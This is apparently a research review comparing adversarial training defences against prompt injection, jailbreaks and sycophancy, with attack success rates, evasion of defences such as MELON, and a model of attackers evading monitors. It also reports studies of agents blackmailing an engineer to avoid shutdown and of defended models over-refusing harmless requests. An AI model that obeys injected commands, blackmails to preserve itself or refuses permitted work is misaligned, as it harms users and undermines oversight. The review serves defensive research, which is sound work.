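A static test can overstate robustness because real attackers can try attacks on the trained model, see what fails and revise them, as PAIR did against the model trained with CHASE. The static success rate is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. An adaptive test usually raises that bound, but a better search might raise it further. The adaptive success rate can also be lower than the static one. Shi and colleagues ran three attack programs against eight defences that left Gemini 2.0 unchanged. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks prepared against the undefended model did better than attacks optimised against the defended one. They suspect that those defences gave the search misleading feedback without removing the weakness, much as gradient masking does in image classifiers. A careful evaluator runs both kinds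 of attack and reports the higher success rate.

### What an adaptive test has to report

The success rate of an adaptive attack means little unless the attacker's level of access is also reported. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker with full access can read the model's weights and compute gradients. One with partial access sees the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, and one with the least access sees only the text the model produces.

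Attackers can also succeed more often when they know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a safeguard that runs the model a second time without the user's request to check whether the documents alone cause the same actions. Their search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

A test should report both how many queries the attacker made while developing the attack and how many attempts the attacker made on the victim. An attacker may send thousands of queries to a private copy of a product, then send the victim a single e-mail. The test should also report the computation, money or human time the attack required. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10.

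### Training defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the twelve rely on training. StruQ and the newer Meta-SecAlign, which LocalAlign starts from, train a model to ignore commands in the data it is given. The third, circuit breaking, targets jailbreaks.

Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as e-mail and a calendar. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries for each, and it succeeded in 96% of them. Against StruQ and circuit breaking, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, and it succeeded every time. This attacker had unusually good access, because it received the defence's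 published description and a score based on the target model's output probabilities. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so a lenient judge does not explain the results.

The attacker's strength matters as much as whether it adapts. Gong and colleagues had adapted GCG to attack Meta-SecAlign, and their version succeeded only 2.4% of the time, though on a smaller model and a different benchmark.

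People still did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75% of them.

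Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. They note that adversarial training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when the training loop included a search for attacks. Their results are therefore strongest as evidence against training on fixed sets, and do not show how well a model would do after repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

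### Training on a wider range of strategies

Training against an adaptive attacker may not be enough if the attacker keeps using the same trick. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem on AgentDojo in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They first took the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several existing defences and averaged these rates. On Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

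Adaptation may not explain the whole increase. To save computation, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 of the 420 cases, and they chose cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable. Even against the undefended model, the most successful static attack succeeded in 46.2% of the full set, while one adaptive attack succeeded in 57.5% of the smaller set.

According to He and colleagues, defences fail for two reasons. The first is that many defences judge whether a text looks like a known injection, so an attacker can get past them by rewording the text. The second is that training on generated attacks may cover very few strategies, even with thousands of examples, because an attacking model rewarded only for success finds one strategy that works and then produces variations on it.

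In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from such a model to a set of fixed ones and trained Qwen3 4B on the combined set. The generated attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of one unseen kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They describe this as a failure to improve robustness to unseen strategies, but the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% over five unseen kinds of static attack, and from 57.5% to 40.0% for an adaptive search. The larger problem may be that the share of clean tasks the model completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

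Their remedy, RETA, pays the attacking model for variety as well as success. A language model describes the strategy behind each new attack, and a program compares the description with a summary of strategies seen earlier. A judge then gives a score $s$ from 1 to 5 for how fully the earlier strategies explain the new one. The reward for variety is

$$r_{\text{div}}=1-\frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An attack that earlier strategies fully explain scores 5 and earns no reward, while one that scores 2 earns 0.75. Successful attacks that score 1 or 2 are added to the collection the program uses to build its next summary, so repeating them soon stops earning a reward.

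The evidence for this reward is suggestive. He and colleagues divided the attacker's training into phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each. With the reward, a held-out attack's success rate fell from 50% against the first defender to 20% against the last, while without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. But the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart.

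RETA also trains the defending model to write out, before each action, whether the latest document contains any attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action follows from the user's task. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing the user's task, not completing the attacker's, and making these checks. The table shows averages over six adaptive attacks.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
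|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

RETA had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but on Qwen3 its completion rate for user tasks under attack was 13 points lower than Meta-SecAlign's. He et al. found that RETA sometimes rejects document content that the user's task requires. In other failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out, the same mismatch between reasoning and action that can occur under user pressure.

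Broader training data probably accounts for much of RETA's robustness. The adaptive search succeeded in 20 of 40 cases (50.0%) after training on static attacks alone, in 7 (17.5%) after training on the attacking model's varied output, and in 3 (7.5%) with the full method. The comparison does not separate the effect of rewarding variety from the effect of using a learned attacker.

These attacks were also weaker than those that Nasr and colleagues used. The adaptive search used their settings but succeeded in only 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen3 4B, while the original search succeeded in 100% against undefended Llama 3.3 70B. A small model may fail to carry out an attacker's task because the task is too hard. RETA's low attack success rates therefore need confirmation on larger models.

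### Matching the activations of a clean prompt

Activation consistency training tries to make an injection irrelevant inside the model. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start with pairs of prompts that are the same except that one contains an injection. They train the model so that its activations on the injected prompt match those of the original model on the clean one:

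$$L=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t]-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2.$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the trained and original models, $\ell$ runs over the layers, and $t$ runs over the positions at the end that both prompts share, usually about six, just before the model starts to reason. The training needs no written answers, and a similar penalty on ordinary prompts helps keep the model useful. The 500 training injections came from fixed templates, so this is not adversarial fine-tuning in the strict sense.

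Shah and colleagues then trained a separate model to attack each defended model by making its response start with a particular word. The attacker had eight attempts at each of 108 test questions, and only one attempt per question had to succeed. They ran a similar test with jailbreaks, giving the attacker 40 attempts per request. They had trained the defended models for this test on harmful requests and rewritten versions of them. The table shows the attackers' success rates before and after the defensive training.

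| Model | Injection, fixed attacks | Injection, learned attacker | Jailbreak, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.7% → 0.2% | 100% → 63.0% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.8% → 0.7% | 96.3% → 59.3% | 100% → 0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% → 34.2% | 90.9% → 49.5% | 97% → 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.3% → 39.3% | 100% → 37.0% | 94% → 1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.9% → 2.0% | 100% → 96.3% | 88% → 33% |

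In the first two columns, the fixed attacks had one attempt each and the learned attacker had eight, but the extra attempts cannot explain the whole gap. On Qwen3 8B, the learned attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 59.3% of questions, so its success rate per attempt was at least 7.4% (59.3% divided by 8), about ten times the 0.7% for fixed attacks.

On gpt-oss-20b, the learned attacker did slightly worse in eight attempts than the fixed attacks did in one. It clearly missed effective attacks, so 37.0% understates the model's vulnerability.

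The same method worked much better against jailbreaks than against injections, even though the jailbreak attacker had more attempts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different attackers and goals, and making a model write one harmless word is easier than making it give dangerous instructions. But the difference fits the earlier argument that refusal is easier to train than faithfulness.

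Training for consistent outputs instead of consistent activations gave less protection against the learned injection attacker on four of the five models. All the tests used single questions, and Shah and colleagues did not try the method on agents that use tools or against attackers with access to the weights.

### Gemini under adaptive attack

Google DeepMind came closer to the full training loop with Gemini 2.5, which it trained on attacks that its own programs had optimised. Shi and colleagues then used three of these programs to try to make the new model disclose a passport number, and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0.

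| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| E-mail | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| E-mail | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The training protects much less against an attacker who can choose which program to use, especially in the calendar scenario, which used a tool left out of training. Beam search, which produces random-looking text, stopped working almost entirely, but the other two programs, which write ordinary language, remained effective. Training on shifted embeddings had likewise protected models better against GCG than against PAIR.

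Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides the training, so the comparison does not isolate the training's effect. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. If they are right, the training helped more than the table shows.

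### Current figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI also repeatedly attacks and retrains its browser agent. But according to The Decoder, the company acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic tests its models against adaptive attackers in several settings, such as coding and operating a computer, and runs a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks. In its results on a benchmark of strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate with a hundred attempts would have been 99%. Some cases must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so a developer cannot work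 out the rate for many attempts from the rate for one.

An attack's chance of success depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

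Newer models are not always more robust. *The model regressed. The harness shipped* (2026), a commentary on the system card for Opus 4.8, reports that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 5, from July 2026, did better. The Decoder reports that its attack success rate on a Gray Swan test was 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

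These results do not cover Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They also come from tests of whole models, sometimes with other safeguards, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training.

### What developers' own tests can establish

Developers can use their own tests to prove that a model is vulnerable, and to compare two versions if they keep the attacks, settings and number of attempts the same. They can also run these tests before release and on systems that outsiders cannot examine.

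A low success rate is harder to interpret. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the attacks Opus 5 will face, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Real attackers do not draw their attacks from the developer's sample, so that limit may not apply to them.

Developers may also test with the same methods they used for training. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did, and say that the protection against other kinds of attack is impossible to quantify. They also tested only scenarios in which the attacker wanted one extra action in a single exchange. However, they attacked the model without the safeguards that Google's products add, so their figures may overstate the danger to users.

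Outside tests can correct for a developer's choice of attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Static disguises almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. An earlier version, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and found that the strongest adaptive search succeeded on 11.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Both versions tested jailbreaks, so their results are only weak evidence about whether the models keep to a user's task.

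### The argument from attacker cost

Adversarial fine-tuning can still be useful for security even if a determined attacker eventually wins. Most security measures can fail, but one that makes attacks slower, rarer or easier to notice still protects people. Shi and colleagues take this view, calling adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. They expect it to push attackers towards methods that require more resources or attract attention.

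Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether each defence could withstand an attacker with ample resources. But their data also give some idea of how many queries an attack needs with and without fine-tuning, because Meta-SecAlign 70B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. The table compares the two models alone and with three safeguards outside the model: MELON and two filters that look for injected text. Each cell gives the adaptive search's success rate and, for the cases where it succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success.

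| Outside safeguard | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta-SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 14 queries | 96%, 37 queries |
| MELON | 95%, 13 queries | 84%, 77 queries |
| Model Armor | 82%, 22 queries | 82%, 70 queries |
| PIGuard | 61%, 45 queries | 64%, 93 queries |

Training made the attacker's search take two to six times as many queries, but it noticeably lowered the attack success rate only when combined with MELON. PIGuard lowered the success rate more than training did, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Meta-SecAlign completed from 73% to 38%.

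Whether a few dozen extra queries matter depends on whether anyone is watching. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and a monitor catches each failed attempt with probability $q$ and then blocks the attacker. If attempts are independent, the chance of success before being caught is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

With $q$ at 20%, an attacker whose attempts succeed 10% of the time wins in 36% of cases. If training lowers $p$ to 1%, that falls to 5%. Without a monitor, $q$ is zero and a persistent attacker always wins eventually, however much training has lowered $p$. Training and monitoring therefore protect better together than either does alone.

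This reasoning fails if the attacker can practise unobserved. Shi and colleagues used programs that develop a single injected text to work on many users' data, so an attacker could prepare the text on a private account and then send it out widely. TAP's best attacks took 2,160 queries in each scenario on Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. In the e-mail scenario, the training did not increase the number of queries TAP needed to develop its attack, but it made the attack fail much more often, which still protects more users.

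Combining training with a reminder in the prompt helped more than training alone. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, but only 6.2% of the time when the prompt included a reminder not to reveal private information. With the same reminder, it succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Most of the protection therefore came from the reminder, which would also get in the way when users want to share private information.

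Limiting what a deceived model can do can provide stronger protection. Some systems, such as CaMeL, plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks would be certain to fail in most of the scenarios. But these systems cannot handle tasks that require the agent to read a document before deciding what to do. Training helps most on those tasks, because the model itself must distinguish useful information from an attacker's command.

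For other kinds of faithfulness, there is often no attacker. A person who rewords a question about a financial filing is not looking for wording that makes the model fail, and someone who disputes an answer will usually give up after a few tries. Training that an optimised attack could defeat may still prevent most of the errors these people would encounter. Adaptive tests do not measure that benefit. Measuring it requires tests on the questions and objections of ordinary users.

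## Effects of the training on other tasks

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training that corrects one failure can change behaviour that the training data did not cover. The CHASE defender, for example, learned to refuse harmless requests for fiction. Researchers look for these effects by applying one kind of training to several tasks, or by training one behaviour and measuring another.

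### Answering as if the added text were absent

Models often answer a plain question well but do worse when the prompt also contains the user's opinion or a jailbreak. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) address this with consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing irrelevant text as it would to the same prompt without that text.

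In the output version, the model's own answer to the clean prompt is the training target, so nobody has to write one. The researchers fine-tune the model to give that same answer when the prompt contains the added text, such as a user's remark that they like a particular wrong option.

The activation version, which Shah and colleagues later used against prompt injection, matches the model's activations on the altered prompt to those on the clean one. Irpan and colleagues first tried this without training, by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered prompt. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, or to 65% when they copied activations at only one layer. In training, matching every position in the prompt caused erratic behaviour, so they matched only the ending that the two prompts share.

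The sycophancy test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Resistance is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested. Accuracy is the share of unaltered questions it answered correctly.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, resistance | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, resistance | Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
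| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Output consistency | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Activation consistency | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| An older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Both versions made Gemma considerably less sycophantic without lowering its accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve, and it gained little from either version.

For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one. This part of the work therefore counts as adversarial fine-tuning, though with only one round of search. The next table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on 1,068 test prompts and how often the models answered 105 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

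| Training | Gemma 3 27B, attack success | Gemma 3 27B, harmless requests answered | Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 97.1% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Output consistency | 11.0% | 89.4% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation consistency | 56.3% | 100% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| An older model's answers | 6.1% | 69.9% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

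The output version gave much more protection but caused more over-refusal, especially on Gemini. Some of the over-refusal came from the settings the researchers chose, since milder settings gave less protection and fewer refusals. They also didn't use the usual remedy of adding examples of harmless requests that look harmful.

General knowledge may have declined too. After jailbreak training with the output version, Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy experiment. Gemma showed no such drop.

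Irpan and colleagues trained separate models for sycophancy and for jailbreaks. Their results show that the same method can address both problems, but they do not show that a model trained to resist a user's opinion will also resist a jailbreak.

### Where the target answers come from

Consistency training uses fresh targets, meaning answers the model itself has just produced. Developers often reuse an older model's answers to save work. Irpan and colleagues argue against this because the developer's rules may have changed since those answers were written, and because the newer model may learn to answer as poorly as the older one did.

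The sycophancy results on Gemini support the second concern. The older answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, and training on them cut Gemini's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The jailbreak results, for which the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family, are less consistent. Trained on these answers, Gemma answered fewer harmless requests than when trained on fresh targets, but Gemini answered more. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the previous generation may not have been outdated enough to do much harm.

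Fresh targets can still fail with a different training objective. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They preferred the model's answer to the clean prompt and rejected its answer to the altered prompt. With DPO, Gemini's resistance to wrong suggestions fell from 86.0% to 73.0%.

A more basic problem is that when the clean answer is wrong, consistency training teaches the model to repeat the error under more conditions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is named for this kind of risk. Irpan and colleagues avoided it by filtering their jailbreak data.

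Questions about documents would need a similar filter. GPT-5-mini was already unfaithful on 28% of the FaithEval questions before Sharma and colleagues reworded them. Without a filter, training on those unfaithful answers would teach the model to be unfaithful on every rewording as well. But a filter needs a judge or a set of correct answers, which makes the method much less simple.

### One method on several language tasks

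*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct comparison of one kind of adversarial training, FreeLB, across four tasks. FreeLB trains a model on shifted embeddings. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B and attacked the model with misspellings and swapped synonyms. The table gives accuracy without and with FreeLB.

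| Task | Clean questions | Attacked questions |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking factual claims | 51.8% → 76.3% | 24.5% → 67.3% |
| Social IQA, social situations | 52.6% → 82.1% | 40.6% → 65.0% |
| HotpotQA, questions that need several passages | 44.0% → 46.8% | 51.0% → 43.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 68.1% → 74.1% | 48.0% → 22.1% |

Accuracy on clean questions rose on all four tasks, but accuracy under attack rose on two and fell on the other two. A developer who tested only clean questions would have missed that the trained model did much worse under attack on CommonsenseQA. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that FreeLB trains on small shifts of the embeddings, whereas the attacks replace whole words or letters. But that mismatch is the same for every task, so it does not explain why accuracy under attack rose on FEVER and fell on CommonsenseQA.

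Some of the published figures conflict. The undefended model answers every question, so its accuracy and failure rate should add up to 100%, but on attacked CommonsenseQA questions they add up to 111%. If the failure rate is correct, accuracy before training was 36.9% instead of 48.0%, still well above the 22.1% after training. On HotpotQA, the undefended model scored higher under attack than on clean questions, so the drop in accuracy there is less certain.

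Abouzaid and colleagues' own defence combines three other methods and can refuse to answer a question. They compute its accuracy only on the questions it answers, which makes it look more useful than it is. On attacked FEVER questions, it refused 81.1% and answered 89.4% of the rest correctly, which is about 17 correct answers per hundred questions, compared with 24 for the model without any defence. Refusing a hostile prompt can be the right response, but these prompts were ordinary questions with altered words, so a user who made a typing error would often get no answer.

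### Fine-tuning with little data

Adversarial training can also help a model learn a task from very few examples. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) tested this in *Small Data, Big Noise*, mainly with methods that train a small share of a model's weights. One of these, LoRA, adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Training on shifted embeddings was tested on Banking77, a task that sorts bank customers' questions by purpose, using the language model DeBERTa and a small part of the data. It improved LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 percentage points on clean questions and by 17 to 19 points on questions with replaced, deleted or swapped words. When all the weights were trained, the average gain was only 0.9 points.

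Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples have a more focused effect when fewer weights can change. LoRA may also have learned the task poorly from so few examples, leaving more room for improvement. The gain was largest on clean questions, which means much of it came from learning the task better in general, as with RAAT on documents.

Training on shifted embeddings gave almost no protection against spelling errors. On BLESS, a task about how two words are related, it raised accuracy on words with a deleted letter only from 60.7% to 60.8%. A missing letter can make a model split a word into different pieces, whose embeddings lie far outside the range of the small shifts used in training. Training helped only when it included the kind of change used in the test. After the researchers added the most harmful single-letter edits, as estimated from the gradient, accuracy on the misspelled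 words rose to 65.1%, while accuracy on clean words stayed almost the same.

For tasks in which the model writes an answer, the researchers had GPT-5.2 produce several variants of each training question, including paraphrases and versions with typing errors, and trained on the variant with the highest loss. The table compares this method with ordinary training and with FreeLB and SMART, two methods that shift embeddings. Each model was trained on 200 examples. SQuAD scores are the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and TweetQA scores measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1).

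| Training | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, sound-alike words | TweetQA, clean | TweetQA, deleted letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 51.6 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 44.0 | 76.6 | 60.6 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 |
| Worst GPT-5.2 variant | 59.8 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 65.6 |

FreeLB lowered the scores on SQuAD and raised them on TweetQA. The two tasks used different language models, so the difference could come from the model or the task. Either way, a result on one question-answering task does not predict the result on another. The GPT-5.2 variants did best throughout, but this comparison does not include training on a randomly chosen variant, so the gain could come from having good paraphrases rather than from choosing the worst one.

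### Alignment training and unwelcome sources

Safety training can reduce a model's faithfulness to documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models have learned in one and contradicts it in the other. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study.

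The models summarised the documents, and a judge model counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. Any difference in faithfulness between the agreeing and contradicting versions must then come from the claim. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the contradicting ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points.

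Every model showed a gap, and the gap was much wider in some larger models. It was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for the 70B version. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are open model families with published versions from different stages of training, so the researchers could track how the gap changed. In Tulu 3 70B, it was 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 after DPO. In OLMo 3 7B, it grew from 5.0 to 11.3 points.

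The kind of failure also changed. After supervised fine-tuning, Tulu 3 70B reversed the source's claim without telling the reader in 6.2% of its summaries of documents about safety and social bias. After DPO, it did so in 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues think the preference data partly cause the gap, because a faithful summary of a harmful or false claim may be labeled as the rejected response. Two experiments on smaller models partly support this. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries were the preferred responses, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. When they instead removed the safety data from training, the gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety-related documents but got slightly worse on documents that contradicted ordinary facts or mathematics. Removing the data is also a poor remedy because the model's average score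 on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

Silent reversals are the most alarming result, but how often they occur depends on the model and the document. On safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet mostly failed by refusing, which a user can see, and reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real posts containing false health claims. When asked directly for a summary, the models were unfaithful to 37–46% of the posts. But they usually softened the claim, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed it.

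### When faithfulness and truthfulness conflict

These failures are hard to correct because, when a document is false, the answer faithful to it can be untrue. Suppose a leaflet states that antibiotics cure flu. A model should answer "antibiotics" if the user asks what the leaflet recommends, but should say that antibiotics do not work against flu if the user asks how to treat it. Many questions do not make clear whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. For example, a user might ask, "What is the treatment for flu?" and a retrieval system might fetch the leaflet.

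When some passages are false, a model's score depends on whether the test measures faithfulness to the passage or truth. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with its own passage, and 10 of the passages are false. A model that always follows the passage gives 100 faithful answers, 90 of them true, while a model that recognises and corrects the false passages gives 100 true answers, 90 of them faithful. Training that moves a model from one pattern to the other will raise its score on one test and lower it on the other.

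A model can often be both faithful to a source and factually accurate by reporting the source's claim and adding that it is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count such answers as faithful, but the same answers fail a test that requires an exact short answer. Instructions can also rule them out by accident. When the researchers told models to report the source without adding any knowledge or opinion, most models became more faithful, but Gemma 3 12B lost 26.3 points on documents about social and safety topics because it had been reporting the claims with disclaimers, which the new instruction banned.

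In adversarial fine-tuning, the desired output has to depend on the user's request as well as the passage. The training data could pair a leaflet containing false medical claims with a request to summarise it and with a request for medical advice. A model trained only on the summary requests could learn to repeat false claims as advice, while one trained only on the advice requests could learn to change the claims in sources it summarises.

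Training against user pressure might cause a similar conflict. A user's false claim and a document's false claim both contradict what the model has learned, so a model that learns to disregard one might also disregard the other. Irpan and colleagues measured general knowledge and over-refusal, but neither measure would reveal this. Checking for it would require running the summary test before and after training.

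### Sycophancy and refusal

Sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests seem related, since too strong a tendency to please users could lead to either. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested the connection by fine-tuning three Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. The researchers then gave each model 296 harmful requests, each followed by a sentence that urged it to comply by expressing praise, trust or disappointment. The refusal rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model, 25.3 in the middle one and 27.7 in the largest.

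The researchers then tried to limit how much sycophancy the models learned from the same data. During training, they added a pattern associated with sycophancy to the models' activations. Because the pattern was already present, training changed the weights less toward producing it. After training, they removed the pattern, and the models were less sycophantic than those trained without it.

Reducing sycophancy mostly did not make the models refuse harmful requests more often when the requests came without added pressure. If sycophancy caused the harmful compliance, refusals should have increased. After adversarial training, the largest model's sycophancy was 53.5 points lower than after ordinary training on the same data, but its refusal rate was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43.0 points lower and refusal was 7.1 points lower. Adding random patterns during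 training sometimes improved refusal as much as adversarial training did.

The benefit was clearer under pressure. In the largest model, the refusal rate rose by 26.4 points, recovering almost all of the loss. The middle model recovered 14.5 of the 25.3 points it had lost, and the smallest ended with a higher refusal rate than before any training. These figures come from selected versions of the models, and Wang and colleagues describe some of the training settings as exploratory. The overlap between the behaviours was also partly built in, because compliance with harmful requests was one of the seven kinds of sycophancy they used to find the activation pattern.

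The experiment shows that training a model to please users can make it less likely to refuse when a user pressures it. The result gives little reason to expect that training against sycophancy will make a model refuse harmful requests more often in general.

### Training on the test or on the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares training on cases like the test with training on a different task. Both were meant to stop AI agents from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of test cases across three kinds of dilemma.

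The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well. They then improved those responses by adding instructions to the prompts that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. In these, the model has no reason to misbehave and no tools to use.

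| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

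Training on the advice worked as well on the original test as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct, showed a difference that the original test had missed. In these audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best.

The quality of the desired outputs mattered a great deal, so the results do not show that the advice worked because it differed from the test. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of test cases. Output quality also explains why adding ethical reasoning to the similar dilemmas helped so much.

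Other indirect training also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They caution that their audits cover a limited set of failures and that they ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models.

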